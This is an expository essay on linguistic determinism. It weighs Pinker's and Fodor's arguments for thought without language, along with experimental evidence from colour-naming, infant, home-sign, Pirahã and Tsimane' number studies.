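Faraday's letter does not settle the matter either. He lacked the word *anode*, but he could explain in English what he wanted it to name, and the letter does not show whether he had the idea before he had the sentences. Refuting the sentence claim requires evidence of reasoning by people who could not have produced the sentences at all.

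## From the 1970s: Fodor, Pinker and the determinist's replies

Children learning their first words cannot yet produce a sentence, so if they already think, the sentence claim is false, at least of them. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that children must already think, because otherwise they could not learn what a word means. The psychologist Steven Pinker presented a similar argument to a much larger audience in *The Language Instinct* (1994), along with several other reasons to deny that people think in English or any other language they speak.

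### Pinker's arguments

Pinker called the idea that thought is the same thing as language a "conventional absurdity", and said that people believe it against all common sense because they vaguely remember hearing it somewhere. In *On Mentalese*, Gaynor (1995) quotes the passage in which Pinker gives most of his reasons, then attacks his conclusion.

Pinker asked how anybody could coin a word if thought depended on words. This argument counts against the vocabulary claim but not the sentence claim, since people who coin a word can usually describe the thing they are naming, as Faraday did.

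He also asked how a child could learn a first word. If children had no thoughts before they had language, they would have nothing to connect with the sound "juice". This counts against the no-language claim. Pinker adds in *Language Acquisition* that children's first words are much alike all over the world, and that about half name objects such as foods, toys and body parts. We would expect this if children already divide their surroundings into such things before they talk, but also if parents everywhere talk to babies about the same things. A determinist can reply that a baby at first only learns to respond to a sound, as the shepherd in the wolf game does, and comes to mean something by it later.

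Pinker thinks young children have more complicated ideas than they can express, because their two- and three-word utterances look like pieces of longer sentences. That is weak evidence of thought without language, since children also understand more language than they can produce. In one experiment, babies who spoke only in single words saw Big Bird tickling Cookie Monster on one screen and Cookie Monster tickling Big Bird on another. They looked more at the screen that matched the sentence they heard, so they already knew something about English word order.

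If thoughts consisted of the words of one language, an English speaker and a Russian speaker could never have the same thought, and translation would be hard to explain. Like circumlocution, translation counts against the vocabulary claim but cannot refute the sentence claim, because both produce a sentence that expresses the thought.

People sometimes say a sentence, stop, and realise that it is not quite what they meant. Pinker infers that what they meant must differ from what they said. Galton made a similar complaint about having to "translate" his results into English. This argument addresses the sentence claim more directly, but it shows only that the thought was not *that* sentence. The speaker often finds a better one, and a determinist can say that she had it half formed all along. Pinker adds that people usually remember the gist of what they read rather than the exact words, so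 they must remember something else, though it might be a shorter sentence.

Pinker's remaining argument concerns ambiguity. "Spring" can mean a season or a metal coil, but nobody thinking about one of them wonders which it is. He concludes that thoughts can't be words. Whole sentences can be ambiguous too. Wolff and Holmes give the example "Kids make nutritious snacks" and point out that readers who notice both meanings must be making a distinction that isn't in the words.

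A determinist can answer that English has two words pronounced "spring". But a speaker can tell them apart only by what they mean, so she needs some grasp of their meanings besides the sound. This is a serious problem for the psychologist John Watson, who thought that thinking was silent speech, but not for any of the four claims, since English has a word for each kind of spring.

### The inference to mentalese

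Pinker concluded that people think in *mentalese*, a hypothetical language in the brain that represents concepts and propositions, including the meanings of words and sentences. On this view, people translate from mentalese when they speak and into it when they listen. He considered English "hopelessly unsuited to serve as our internal medium of computation".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, mentalese has words that combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they fit together. Someone who believes that whales are mammals has a mental sentence containing a symbol for whales and one for mammals. One of Fodor's reasons for comparing thought to language was that anyone who can think "I love mice" can also think "mice love me". This is easy to explain if both thoughts contain the same symbols arranged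 differently.

Pinker's arguments from coinage, translation and the rest suggest that people use something other than spoken words when they think, but they do not show that it resembles a language. Pinker accepts that people also think in images. In *Pinker on the thinker*, the philosopher David Cole discusses Pinker's example of people without language who rebuilt broken locks, and objects that they may have done so by visual imagery. Cole adds that spiders build marvellous things, but nobody infers that they think in "spiderese".

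This objection does not help the determinist much. People who repair a lock by picturing its parts are still thinking without words, unless Müller is right that picturing is not thinking.

Gaynor objects that if all thought takes place in an innate mentalese, then mentalese limits what people can think. On that view, language would be like eyeglasses that only sharpen what people could already see. He prefers to compare language to a toolkit that also contains a microscope, a telescope and a tool for making new lenses.

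A limit set by mentalese would not be linguistic determinism, because it would be the same whatever language a person spoke. But Gaynor is right that Pinker's arguments do not show that language adds nothing to thought, since people may have some thoughts without words and still need words for others. Hallaste's (2013) bachelor's thesis, *Pinker's Dilemma*, also argues that a language of thought is compatible with linguistic relativity, so evidence for mentalese does not refute this weaker view.

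### How Fodor's learner learns a word

Fodor had argued for an inner language nineteen years before Pinker's book, by asking what happens when somebody learns a word. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, explain his argument with a made-up word, "flurg". An experimenter shows a learner cards, asks her which are flurg and tells her each time whether she is right. Suppose "flurg" means green. When a card with a green circle turns out to be flurg, she may guess that the word means "circle". When a card with a red circle turns out not to be, she gives up this guess and tries others until she arrives at green.

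But she can't guess that "flurg" means green, or notice that all the flurg cards are green, unless she can already think about green. So she learned from the experiment only which concept the word expresses.

Fodor thought that all word learning worked this way. Children learning their first language would therefore need an inner language in which to frame their guesses, one that can express whatever the words mean. He concluded that nobody can learn a language more expressive than one they already know (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025, *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*).

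If Fodor was right, his argument refutes more of determinism than any of Pinker's does. On his account, a child who learns the word "juice" could already think about juice, so the vocabulary claim and the no-language claim are both false. The acquisition claim is also false, because a child who needs a concept to learn a word can't use that word to form the concept. The sentence claim might still be true of adults, because their English might by then be able to express everything their mentalese can.

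### Why the carburettor is a problem

In Fodor's account, the people who learned the word "carburettor" could already think about carburettors. He restated the reasoning at a conference in 2005, and the transcript by Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, records the argument as follows:

1. If people learn concepts at all, they do so by forming guesses and testing them.
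2. They have to frame their guesses in concepts they already have, so they cannot learn a concept that has no simpler concepts as parts.
3. Most concepts have no simpler parts.
4. So people do not learn most of their concepts.

If "bachelor" means an unmarried man, a learner could build the concept from "unmarried" and "man". Fodor thought that definitions like this are rare, and Laurence and Margolis go through his example, the verb "to paint". Defining it as covering something with paint fails, because a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders with paint has not painted them. Adding that a person must do it also fails, because someone who kicks over a bucket and covers her new shoes with paint has not painted them. Adding that she must do it on purpose is still not enough, because Michelangelo covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint on purpose, and he was painting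 a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. Even requiring that the person's main aim be to cover the surface fails, because when Michelangelo dipped his brush, his main aim was to cover its tip with paint, and he was not painting the brush.

In a 1981 essay, Fodor concluded that nearly all concepts that single words express are innate, including the concept of a carburettor. Experience "triggers" them but doesn't teach them. On this view, an adult who knows 60,000 words would have at least that many innate concepts, and everyone would have concepts for things nobody has invented yet. He ended the essay by admitting, "I am not convinced myself".

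The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have foreseen carburettors and bureaucrats. Patricia Churchland, another philosopher, thought the conclusion so implausible that it refuted the whole idea of a language of thought. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. Laurence and Margolis complain that neither Putnam nor Churchland says which premise is false, and that this leaves it a mystery how people learn concepts.

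Cain, who defends Fodor against Pinker in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, says Pinker rejects the premise that most concepts have no simpler parts. The psychologist Jean Mandler, who spoke after Fodor in 2005, rejected the premise that people have to learn concepts by testing guesses. She thinks babies use about sixteen innate ideas of space and movement to simplify what they see into descriptions. In her view, they first think of an animal as something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance.

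Laurence and Margolis suggest how a child might acquire a concept that has no parts. When she sees an animal with an unfamiliar shape, she assumes that animals with this shape share a hidden nature, and sets up a new mental symbol for them. Neither this account nor Mandler's requires words, so one can reject Fodor's conclusion about carburettors without accepting determinism.

Fodor retracted this radical view in a 1998 book, as Cowie reports in *Mad Dog Nativism*. But in 2005 he offered a shorter argument that does not assume concepts lack parts. Fodor argued that to test the guess that "bachelor" means an unmarried man, the learner has to think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can do that already has the concept of a bachelor. He concluded that "you can't learn a concept you don't already have".

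Margolis and Laurence (2011) dispute this in *Learning Matters*. One of their replies is that people may learn by revising concepts they already have. A boy who combines "unmarried" and "man" for the first time has learned something by doing so, even before he tests whether the combination is what "bachelor" means.

Fodor also said that his shorter argument does not show that concepts are innate, because people might acquire them in some way other than learning. This concession weakens his case against the acquisition claim. If people can acquire concepts without testing guesses, hearing a word or making one up might be part of how they acquire some concepts.

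### Kepler's moving force

Fodor's learner finds out what an existing word means, whereas the argument from coinage concerns the person who gives a word its meaning. The psychologist Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, discusses *vis motrix* (Latin for "moving force"), a term the astronomer Johannes Kepler introduced for whatever the sun gives out that makes the planets move.

Kepler had much of the idea before he introduced the term. He knew that the outer planets have farther to travel and also move more slowly. In a 1596 book, he proposed that a "moving soul" in the sun drives all the planets and acts more weakly on the distant ones.

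He then compared this influence with light, which also weakens as it spreads, and with magnetism. In a new edition of the book in 1621, he recalled that the comparison with light had convinced him that the cause was physical. He told readers that if they replaced the word "soul" with "force", they would have the principle behind his later astronomy.

Once Kepler had the term, he could ask how the force changes with distance and use the answer to work out how a planet's speed changes along its orbit. But the term did not fix what later astronomers could think. Kepler thought the sun had to push the planets to keep them moving. Isaac Newton, whose idea of gravity descends from Kepler's force, thought they would keep moving anyway and that gravity changes their course.

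### Forming the concept and the word together

A determinist can reply that Kepler formed the concept of a force from the sun when he chose the word "force", and that until then he had the concept of a soul, which had its own word. Kepler's writings do not rule this out. He said he made the change because of a comparison with light, but he may have made that comparison in words.

The reply defends the no-language claim better than it defends the view that language limits thought. If a new concept can arrive together with a new term, then Kepler's Latin in 1596 did not stop him from forming a new concept later. The determinist could add that Kepler built the term from two ordinary Latin words, but would then be giup the vocabulary claim for the sentence claim, as Müller did in his reply about the shop.

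Some determinists prefer to deny that anyone invented a first word. They can say that thought and language developed in small steps, each making the next possible. Ebbels suggested something similar in 1887, although he was arguing against Müller. Pinker also thinks that language evolved gradually. He estimates that our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, which leaves about 300,000 generations for language to develop.

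Like Condillac's account, this answers Rousseau's puzzle. Language could have begun without any creature thinking up a word before it had language, so the no-language claim could still be true.

Appealing to small steps does not rescue the view that language limits thought. When somebody has a new thought, either their language could already express it, so they did not need a new word to have it, or it could not, so they have gone beyond the limit, even if only slightly. Kepler's change from "soul" to "force" is an example of the first case, because he could explain in Latin why he was making it. To avoid both possibilities, the determinist has to say again that the thought and the word arrive together.

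### Words that save memory

The linguist Stephen Levinson argues in *Language and mind* (2003) that a word can pack a complex idea into a single unit that people can hold in memory.

Rule and Piantadosi show how this could extend what a person can think. Imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time. It cannot directly have a thought that needs six, but it can pack the symbols into two units of three, name each unit, and combine the names. If it combined five names that each stood for five symbols, it could have a thought of 25 symbols. If it then named five such thoughts and combined those names, it could reach 125.

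Whether this counts as thinking something new depends on what one means by "can". Adding a function to a Python program does not let the language do anything it could not do before, but it lets the programmer write in one line what used to take a page. Rule and Piantadosi argue that the human mind, with unlimited time and memory, could already carry out any possible computation. In that sense, words cannot add to what people can think. But people have limited time and memory, so packing ideas together can make some thoughts possible for the first time. Fodor granted much the same in 1975, but he was mainly interested in what a mind could do without such limits.

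Kepler's *vis motrix* stood for something like "whatever comes from the sun, pushes the planets round and gets weaker with distance". He could think of this before he had the term, so the vocabulary claim is still false. Once he had the term, he could treat the idea as a single item in longer reasoning. If he could not have managed some of that reasoning without the term, the term made a new thought possible. But he could also have kept track of a long argument on paper. The names in Rule and Piantadosi's example are also mental symbols, which need not be words anybody says.

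A name may also keep referring to the same kind of thing when a description would not. Rule and Piantadosi describe an example from the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf. Suppose a woman can think of a sandwich only as "the thing I had for lunch". If she has pizza tomorrow, the description will apply to pizza instead. A lasting symbol for sandwiches would let her think about them whatever she had for lunch.

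This example is less impressive than it looks, because "two slices of bread with a filling" would work on any day. But people can't always give such a good description. Kepler could describe what his force did but not what it was, and the name let him keep thinking about it while he tried to find out.

### Carey's bootstrapping

Carey argues that people can learn some words before they have the concepts the words express. She calls this process *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Lifting yourself by your own bootstraps is impossible, and Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, keeps the metaphor partly because many people have argued that the learning she describes is impossible too.

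Her main example is how children learn numbers:

1. Babies can keep track of up to three or four objects, using a separate mental symbol for each one. They can also estimate the size of larger groups, but only roughly. Neither ability lets them think of exactly ten things.
2. Shortly after they turn two, American middle-class children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" and so on. At first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d".
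3. They learn what "one" means and treat the other number words as meaning roughly "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and after that "three" and "four". They may do this by matching a group of things with a remembered model, such as a pair.
4. They notice that when they move one word along the list, from "two" to "three" for instance, the group has one more thing in it.
5. They infer that this is true of the whole list, so that "seven" means one more than "six".

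Children can recite the list of number words about a year and a half before they understand it. During that time, those who know only "one" and "two" cannot fetch five objects when asked, estimate the size of larger groups in number words, or say how many there will be after one more joins a group of five. Children who succeed at one of these tasks succeed at the others too. This suggests that they have grasped how counting works and have not just learned a few more words.

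The acquisition claim is that some concepts depend on words that people learn before they understand them. If Carey is right, this claim is true, and Fodor was wrong to think that learners always need to have the concept first.

Children get number words from adults who already understand them, but Kepler coined *vis motrix* himself. In Carey's account, the term began as a placeholder that got its meaning from its connections with other terms, such as "sun" and "planet". Comparisons with light and magnetism then gave it more content. Before coining the term, Kepler had the facts about the planets and a question about their cause. He had a partial idea of what the term was to mean while he was coining it, and a fuller one afterwards.

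This weakens the argument from coinage, whose premise is that a person who gives a word its meaning must already have that meaning in mind. Kepler needed only a rough idea of what the term was for. But he did need that rough idea, and he could express it in Latin before he introduced the term.

Carey's account also does not explain how people first counted past four, when nobody could teach them a list. They may have used another placeholder, such as a row of notches. Jedediah Allen and Mark Bickhard, in a commentary published with Carey's paper, ask why the placeholders have to be language. If symbols can get meaning from their relations to each other, private mental symbols might work as well as words.

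The philosopher Georges Rey argues in *Innate and Learned* (2014) that bootstrapping is circular. Analogies help only people who can understand them. To infer that every word on the list means one more than the last, children must be able to think "one more than the last" about numbers they have never considered. The first four words don't force that conclusion, since children could infer instead that each word after "four" means twice as many as the last. If they choose "one more" because they could already think it, bootstrapping has not given them that ability.

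Carey answers that this power comes from combining abilities that children already had separately: reciting a list in order, keeping track of a few individual things and telling one thing from several. None of these abilities alone lets them think of exactly seven. She claims only that children cannot define the concept of seven using the symbols they had as babies, not that it "comes from nowhere".

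Rey distinguishes between what a mind could in principle express and what it can use at a given time, and he allows that bootstrapping might increase what it can use. That is enough for the acquisition claim. If children cannot think of exactly seven until they have learned to count, it makes little practical difference that their minds could always have built the concept. But this does not show that words are necessary unless nothing else could do the same job.

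### Where this leaves the four claims

The table shows how far Pinker's and Fodor's arguments succeed against each claim, after allowing for these replies.

| Argument | Defeats | Weakens | Leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People coin words | The vocabulary claim | The no-language claim, if somebody deliberately coined the first words | The sentence and acquisition claims |
| Children learn first words | None | The vocabulary and no-language claims, and the sentence claim for children who cannot yet talk | The acquisition claim |
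| Translation is possible | None | The vocabulary claim | The other three |
| A sentence can miss what the speaker meant | None | The vocabulary and sentence claims | The no-language and acquisition claims |
| One ambiguous word serves two thoughts | None | None | All four |
| Learners must already be able to think what a word means (Fodor) | None, because critics dispute his premises | The vocabulary, no-language and acquisition claims, and the sentence claim for children | The sentence claim for adults |

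## From 1999: what people can think without the words for it

Fodor and Pinker reasoned about what a person must already be able to think to learn or coin a word. Psychologists have since tested people who lack particular words, including adults whose languages divide things up differently, babies who could not talk yet, and deaf people who grew up without a language and made up their own signs. Most of them could think about things they had no word for. But some had trouble with exact numbers, and perhaps with other people's mistaken beliefs. These difficulties are the best evidence that a few ideas depend on words.

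### Different names for the same bottles

In 1999 Barbara Malt and four colleagues published an experiment in which speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese named photographs of 60 everyday containers. The English speakers mostly called 19 of them jars, 16 bottles and 15 just containers. The Spanish speakers, who lived in Argentina, used the word *frasco* for 28, and the Chinese speakers used the word *ping* for 40.

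The researchers also asked speakers of each language to sort the photographs into piles by how similar the containers were. The three groups agreed much more closely on similarity than on names. If Chinese speakers could draw only the distinctions that their names for containers mark, they would have found 40 of the 60 much alike, but they did not.

All three groups lived with similar factory-made goods, which may have taught them to see the same similarities. The photographs were also in front of them, so Müller would have called this seeing rather than thinking. Wolff and Holmes describe a study that deals with part of this objection, in which Korean and English speakers remembered locations in much the same way, although they described them differently.

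Wolff and Holmes also describe experiments in which people's languages did matter, but mainly when they were about to speak. English verbs usually name the manner of a movement, as "jog" does, while Greek verbs usually name its path. English and Greek speakers who expected to describe short films looked at different parts of them. When they simply watched, their eyes moved in much the same way until the end. English and Spanish speakers judged the similarity of events in line with their own languages only if they had described the events.

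These results are a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only language. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared 196 basic words across 81 languages. Using two computer models that represent a word's meaning as a list of numbers, they checked whether pairs of words that were close in one language were also close in another. The correlation between two languages averaged only about .09 in one model and .07 in the other. If people's thinking differed this much, Malt's three groups should have disagreed about the containers. Wang and colleagues tested no people, and they offer their results as a prediction about human judgments.

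### Two Russian words for blue

Russian has no general word for blue, so its speakers must call a dark blue *siniy* and a light blue *goluboy*. To find out whether this affects how they see colours, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, tested 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers living around Boston. Each person saw three blue squares at a time and pressed a key to show which of the bottom two matched the top one. The squares stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember a colour.

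In some rounds, people also had to silently rehearse eight digits or picture a grid with four black squares. The digits were meant to occupy the part of the mind that handles words, and the grid was an equally hard task without words.

The table gives average times in milliseconds for pairs of similar shades. "Different names" means the two shades fell on opposite sides of the line the person drew between dark and light blue.

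| Speakers | Second task | Different names | Same name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | None | 1,164 | 1,288 |
| Russian | Picturing a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 |
| Russian | Rehearsing digits | 1,325 | 1,260 |
| English | None | 900 | 914 |
| English | Picturing a grid | 911 | 922 |
| English | Rehearsing digits | 952 | 955 |

Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two blues had different names. They kept this advantage while remembering a grid pattern but lost it while rehearsing digits. Winawer and colleagues concluded that Russian speakers silently call up the names while they compare the colours, and that Russian had not permanently changed their eyesight. If it had, rehearsing digits would have made no difference. When the shades were farther apart, the names made no difference in any condition.

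English speakers could still tell the two blues apart, choosing the right square 96.5% of the time. When the researchers asked them to sort the shades into light and dark blue, they drew the line in almost exactly the same place as the Russian speakers. Winawer and colleagues describe the difference much as Jakobson might have, saying that Russian speakers cannot avoid making the distinction and English speakers can.

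The effect is now in doubt. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the matching task with 17 Russian speakers and 18 others in Aberdeen, and then with 20 Russian speakers in Moscow. In Aberdeen they tested each pair of shades 40 times per person, whereas Winawer's team had used four trials per pair in each condition. Neither experiment found an advantage for blues with different names. In Moscow the average time was 567 milliseconds with the difference in names taken into account and 568 without it.

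Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the original advantage came from the dark shades. The eye responds largely to how much a colour contrasts with its background. Against a background with a brightness of 43, squares with a brightness of 6 and 10 are 86% and 77% darker, so both look very dark. Squares of 38 and 42 also differ by four units but are only 12% and 2% darker than the background, so one stands out and the other almost disappears. Dark pairs with the same name could therefore have taken longer for reasons unrelated to words, especially among the Russian speakers, who were slower overall.

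That explanation does not account for why rehearsing digits removed the advantage, since a dark pair is just as hard to tell apart while someone is rehearsing numbers. Martinovic and colleagues did not include a second task, and they could reproduce only 15 of the original 20 shades. Still, they ran far more trials per person, and an effect of words that appears only with slow responses and particular shades would be fragile.

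Other evidence that colour words change what people see has weakened. In 2006 Aubrey Gilbert and colleagues reported that English speakers spotted a green square among blue ones faster when it was on their right, the side that the language half of the brain sees first. Several teams have since failed to replicate this. Researchers had also found that Greek speakers, who have two basic words for blue, show an unusually strong early brain response to changes between light and dark blue. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, found that this response depends on how strongly the colours contrast, regardless of what they are called.

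A computer simulation can still produce the effect. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, networks that stood in for Russian speakers came to represent different blues as less alike than the "English" networks did, but the two groups did not differ on greens. This shows that learning two words could separate two shades in such a network, but it doesn't show that this happens in people. The dispute over Russian blues concerns linguistic relativity and is over fractions of a second. Neither side thinks that anybody is unable to see or think of a colour.

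### A Korean distinction in English-speaking babies

English speakers use *in* both for an apple in a bowl and for a letter in an envelope that barely holds it. Korean speakers have to choose between *kkita*, which means fitting things tightly together, such as a cap and a pen, and a different verb for putting something loosely into a container.

Hespos and Spelke (2004), in *Conceptual precursors to language*, tested whether five-month-olds from English-speaking homes notice the difference between tight and loose fits. They repeatedly showed each baby one kind of event, such as an object going snugly into a container, until the baby lost interest. Then they showed both kinds. The babies looked longer at the kind they had not seen before, so they could tell the two apart. The babies also divided a range of fits into two kinds, roughly as Korean adults do and English-speaking adults did not.

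These babies could not have learned the distinction from words, because they knew none and the language around them does not require it. Korean children presumably notice it too, and then learn which verb goes with which kind. This is how Locke thought people learned names, and it counts against the vocabulary claim.

How far this result counts as evidence depends on whether noticing a tight fit is a thought. Looking longer at something new shows only that a baby can tell it from the old. But Hespos and Spelke connect the distinction between tight and loose fits with what babies, like some other animals, expect of solid objects. An object that fits tightly moves when its container moves, while a loose one can slide about inside. If the babies noticed that difference, they had something closer to an idea of how things work than to a sensation.

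The English-speaking adults in the study did worse than the babies, but this does not show, as a determinist might argue, that a language can overwrite distinctions people drew before they learned it. *Tight and loose are not created equal* reports that adult English speakers are sensitive to tightness of fit too. Like Korean speakers, they notice it more readily when they see things that fit tightly than things that fit loosely. Elizabeth Spelke's own view, according to the Harvard Gazette (2004), is that distinctions a language does not mark go "unspoken" as children grow up. English speakers can also state this one whenever it matters, for example when buying shoes.

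### Deaf children who make up a language

Eighteenth-century philosophers could only imagine people who had to make up their first signs, but such people exist. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and a child who cannot hear speech and never meets a signer has no language to learn. Many of these children make up gestures to use with their families. Researchers call such a system *home sign* and its users home signers.

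In 1977 Susan Goldin-Meadow and Heidi Feldman described six young deaf children in the United States whose parents were raising them to speak and lip-read. Each child had made up gestures and combined them in regular ways. For example, a child who wanted somebody to open a jar might point at it and then twist a hand in the air. The mothers gestured too, but Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander later found that the children's gestures were more systematic, so the children had not simply copied their mothers.

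The child with the jar knows what he wants before anybody has taught him a sign for it, and his twisting hand imitates an action he has already seen. Here Reid's natural language is turning into something more like an artificial one. The gesture is also a good case of coinage, because the child had no second language to take the idea from, whereas the Navajo code talkers took theirs from English. Müller would have replied that a twist of the hand is itself a word, since he counted a shaken fist as one. But the child's family knew no such word until he made it, so he must have had a reason to choose that gesture.

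Until the 1970s most deaf people in Nicaragua had only home sign. Then the government opened special schools in Managua, and by the early 1980s several hundred deaf children were attending them. The teachers had little success teaching them Spanish. The children pooled their gestures in the playground and on the buses, and within a few years they had a common language, which linguists now call Nicaraguan Sign Language. Younger children who arrived later learned it from the older ones and made it more elaborate.

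Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek showed in 2004 how Nicaraguan Sign Language had changed. They asked signers to retell a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street. The oldest signers mostly showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture while talking. Signers who had joined the community later tended to make one sign for rolling and then another for going down. The oldest signers had plainly seen the cat do both things, and their single movement showed both, but they lacked a way to express one without the other.

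Rousseau could not see how people without a language could agree on one. The Nicaraguan children did not need to agree in advance, because they met every day, had plenty to say and could copy whatever worked. But they had advantages over the first speakers he imagined. They lived among people who talked and had already named the things around them, and their families had gestured to them for years.

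### Home signers and numbers above three

Home signers can tell others about objects, actions and wishes, but they have trouble with exact numbers. Elizabet Spaepen and four colleagues reported this in 2011, after testing four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had jobs and used money but had never learned a sign language. Gizmodo's *Without language, numbers make no sense* describes one of the tests, in which the adults retold picture stories that depended on a number, such as one about ten sheep in a pen.

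The home signers used their fingers to show how many things there were. They were right up to three. Above that, they were often wrong but seldom far off. When they saw more than three objects, they also did not always put out the same number themselves. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school and deaf people who had learned American Sign Language did not have this trouble, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling can explain it.

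Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) point out that this pattern fits the two abilities that Carey's account of counting starts from: keeping exact track of a few things and estimating larger groups. According to Carrigan, Coppola and Shusterman (2022), newborns and other animals have both.

The home signers had a gesture for "about seven": they held up about seven fingers. A memory test suggests why it did not work as a number word. Home signers could remember a series of gestures for objects as well as Spanish speakers could remember a series of nouns. But only the home signers got worse at remembering numbers as the numbers got larger. For four, they seem to have remembered each finger separately, as "one and one and one and one", while Spanish speakers remembered a single word.

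Home signers live in a society that uses numbers, but they miss the conversations in which other people argue about prices, count change or ask a child how old she is. Gizmodo's account therefore goes too far when it treats them as a clean test in which any difference must come from language alone. Spaepen's team showed that living among people who use numbers is not enough, but their results do not show whether the difference comes from lacking number words or from lacking the practice that usually goes with them.

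In the same year, Molly Flaherty and Ann Senghas tested 30 deaf adults in Nicaragua who differed in how well they could count. Those who could keep track of exact quantities had memorised a series of number signs, either the conventional one or a homemade one that used fingers to show each number. Some of them had learned to count only as adults. So a person needs an ordered set of symbols to do this, but need not have learned it in childhood or as part of a full language.

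### The Pirahã and the row of balloons

The best-known evidence on numbers comes from the Pirahã. In 2004 Peter Gordon set out rows of objects, such as nuts or batteries, and asked Pirahã adults to put out the same number. He reported that they did well with two or three objects and worse as the number grew, though they still tended to put out more when he showed them more. He called this a rare and perhaps unique case of strong linguistic determinism.

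The size of the errors shows that people were estimating, rather than counting and sometimes losing count. Gordon found that above three, their answers varied around the right number with a standard deviation of about 15% of that number. That is 0.6 for four objects and 1.5 for ten. If the errors follow a bell curve, a person would get the exact number about 60% of the time for four objects and about 26% of the time for ten.

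Michael Frank and three colleagues ran new tests with 14 Pirahã adults and published the results in 2008. They first asked people to say how many spools of thread they saw. When the researchers began with ten spools and took them away one by one, people used the word that Gordon had taken to mean roughly "one" for as many as six spools, so the language has no word that means exactly one.

They then repeated Gordon's matching tasks with spools and balloons. When the spools stood in a row in full view, people put out exactly the right number of balloons almost every time, even for large numbers. People made mistakes when the researchers hid the spools first, dropped them one by one into a can, or asked for the balloons in a line at a right angle to the spools.

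These tasks differ in whether a person can succeed by pairing. Someone laying a table can put one cup at each place and end up with as many cups as places without knowing how many there are. The Pirahã could match a row of spools this way by putting a balloon next to each one. Once the spools were out of sight, they needed some way to keep the quantity in mind. Laying the balloons in a line at a right angle to the spools raises a similar problem, because the balloons no longer sit beside the spools they match. English speakers would count the spools and remember "seven", but they also fall back on estimates when experimenters stop them from counting by making them repeat speech aloud.

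In this study, Frank and his colleagues concluded that number words do not change people's underlying representations of number. They called the words a cognitive technology for keeping track of how many things there are when time passes, when the things are somewhere else, or when they are heard instead of seen. *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number* takes the same view, that numerals are a means of storing and working with quantities. Summaries of Frank's study often miss this conclusion. Wolff and Holmes, for example, write that Frank and his colleagues agreed with Gordon that gaps in the Pirahã language had caused gaps in the speakers' concepts.

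On that reading, the Pirahã understand that two rows can match exactly and that one extra balloon breaks the match, and what they lack is a way to keep track of an exact quantity from one place to another. But people can pair up the objects in two rows without thinking of exactly seven, so the result does not show that the Pirahã have that concept.

In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora reported that Pirahã adults in another village made mistakes above three even when they only had to pair objects in plain view. They suggested that Frank's team got different results because it tested people from a village where Madora had earlier taught some number skills, using newly made-up Pirahã words. If they are right, a little teaching made a difference, which supports the acquisition claim and suggests that pairing objects exactly is less automatic than Frank's results imply. However, both studies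 tested few people, and the explanation relies on a guess about what the villagers remembered from the lessons.

The Pirahã differ from city dwellers in many ways besides their number words, so comparing the two groups makes the effect of those words hard to isolate. Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi avoided this problem in 2022 by testing 30 adults from a single people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, who differ in how high they can count. Each person matched quantities exactly up to some number and only roughly beyond it. That number was never reliably higher than the highest number the person could count to.

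This is strong evidence that exact number and counting go together, though it leaves some doubt about which comes first. Perhaps some people cannot learn the word for nine until they understand what nine is. The children Carey studied are evidence against this, because they recite the list of number words long before they understand it. So are the signers in Flaherty and Senghas's study who learned to count as adults and could then do the tasks.

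Number words also seem to do more than help people learn. Wolff and Holmes describe an experiment in which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues taught Russian–English bilinguals sums in one of their languages. The bilinguals later solved exact sums faster in that language, but estimated equally fast in either. They had apparently stored the exact answers in words and the estimates in some other form.

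### Which corner, and who knows

Older and younger Nicaraguan signers had learned the same language at different stages of its growth. In 2010 Jennie Pyers and four colleagues compared signers in their thirties, who had joined the community early in its history, with signers in their twenties, who had learned a richer version of the language at about the same age. The younger signers were more consistent in how they signed left and right and in mentioning the landmark when they described where something was.

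The researchers hid an object in a corner of a small rectangular room with one coloured wall, then blindfolded each person and turned them round until they were disoriented. From the shape of the room, a person could work out only that the object was, for example, in a corner with a long wall on the left. Two corners fit that description, so anybody who relied on shape alone would be right half the time. To do better, a person had to combine the shape with the colour, as in "left of the red wall". In a second task, the researchers hid an object in a small box and rotated the box out of the person's sight.

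The younger signers did better at both tasks. People who signed left and right consistently were better at finding the corner after being turned around, and people who consistently mentioned the landmark were better with the rotated box. This pairing is the strongest part of the evidence, because differences in age or schooling alone would not explain why each kind of signing went with a different task.

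But each group was small, as is the whole community of early signers, and a correlation does not show that the signs caused the success. Animals are a more serious problem for the claim that people need words to combine shape with colour. Monkeys, fish and newly hatched chicks have all found the right corner by using both, and toddlers who do not yet talk about left and right can do it in larger rooms. The signers' results fit linguistic relativity, a weaker view than the acquisition claim, on which words for left and right make it easier to attend to the combination and remember it.

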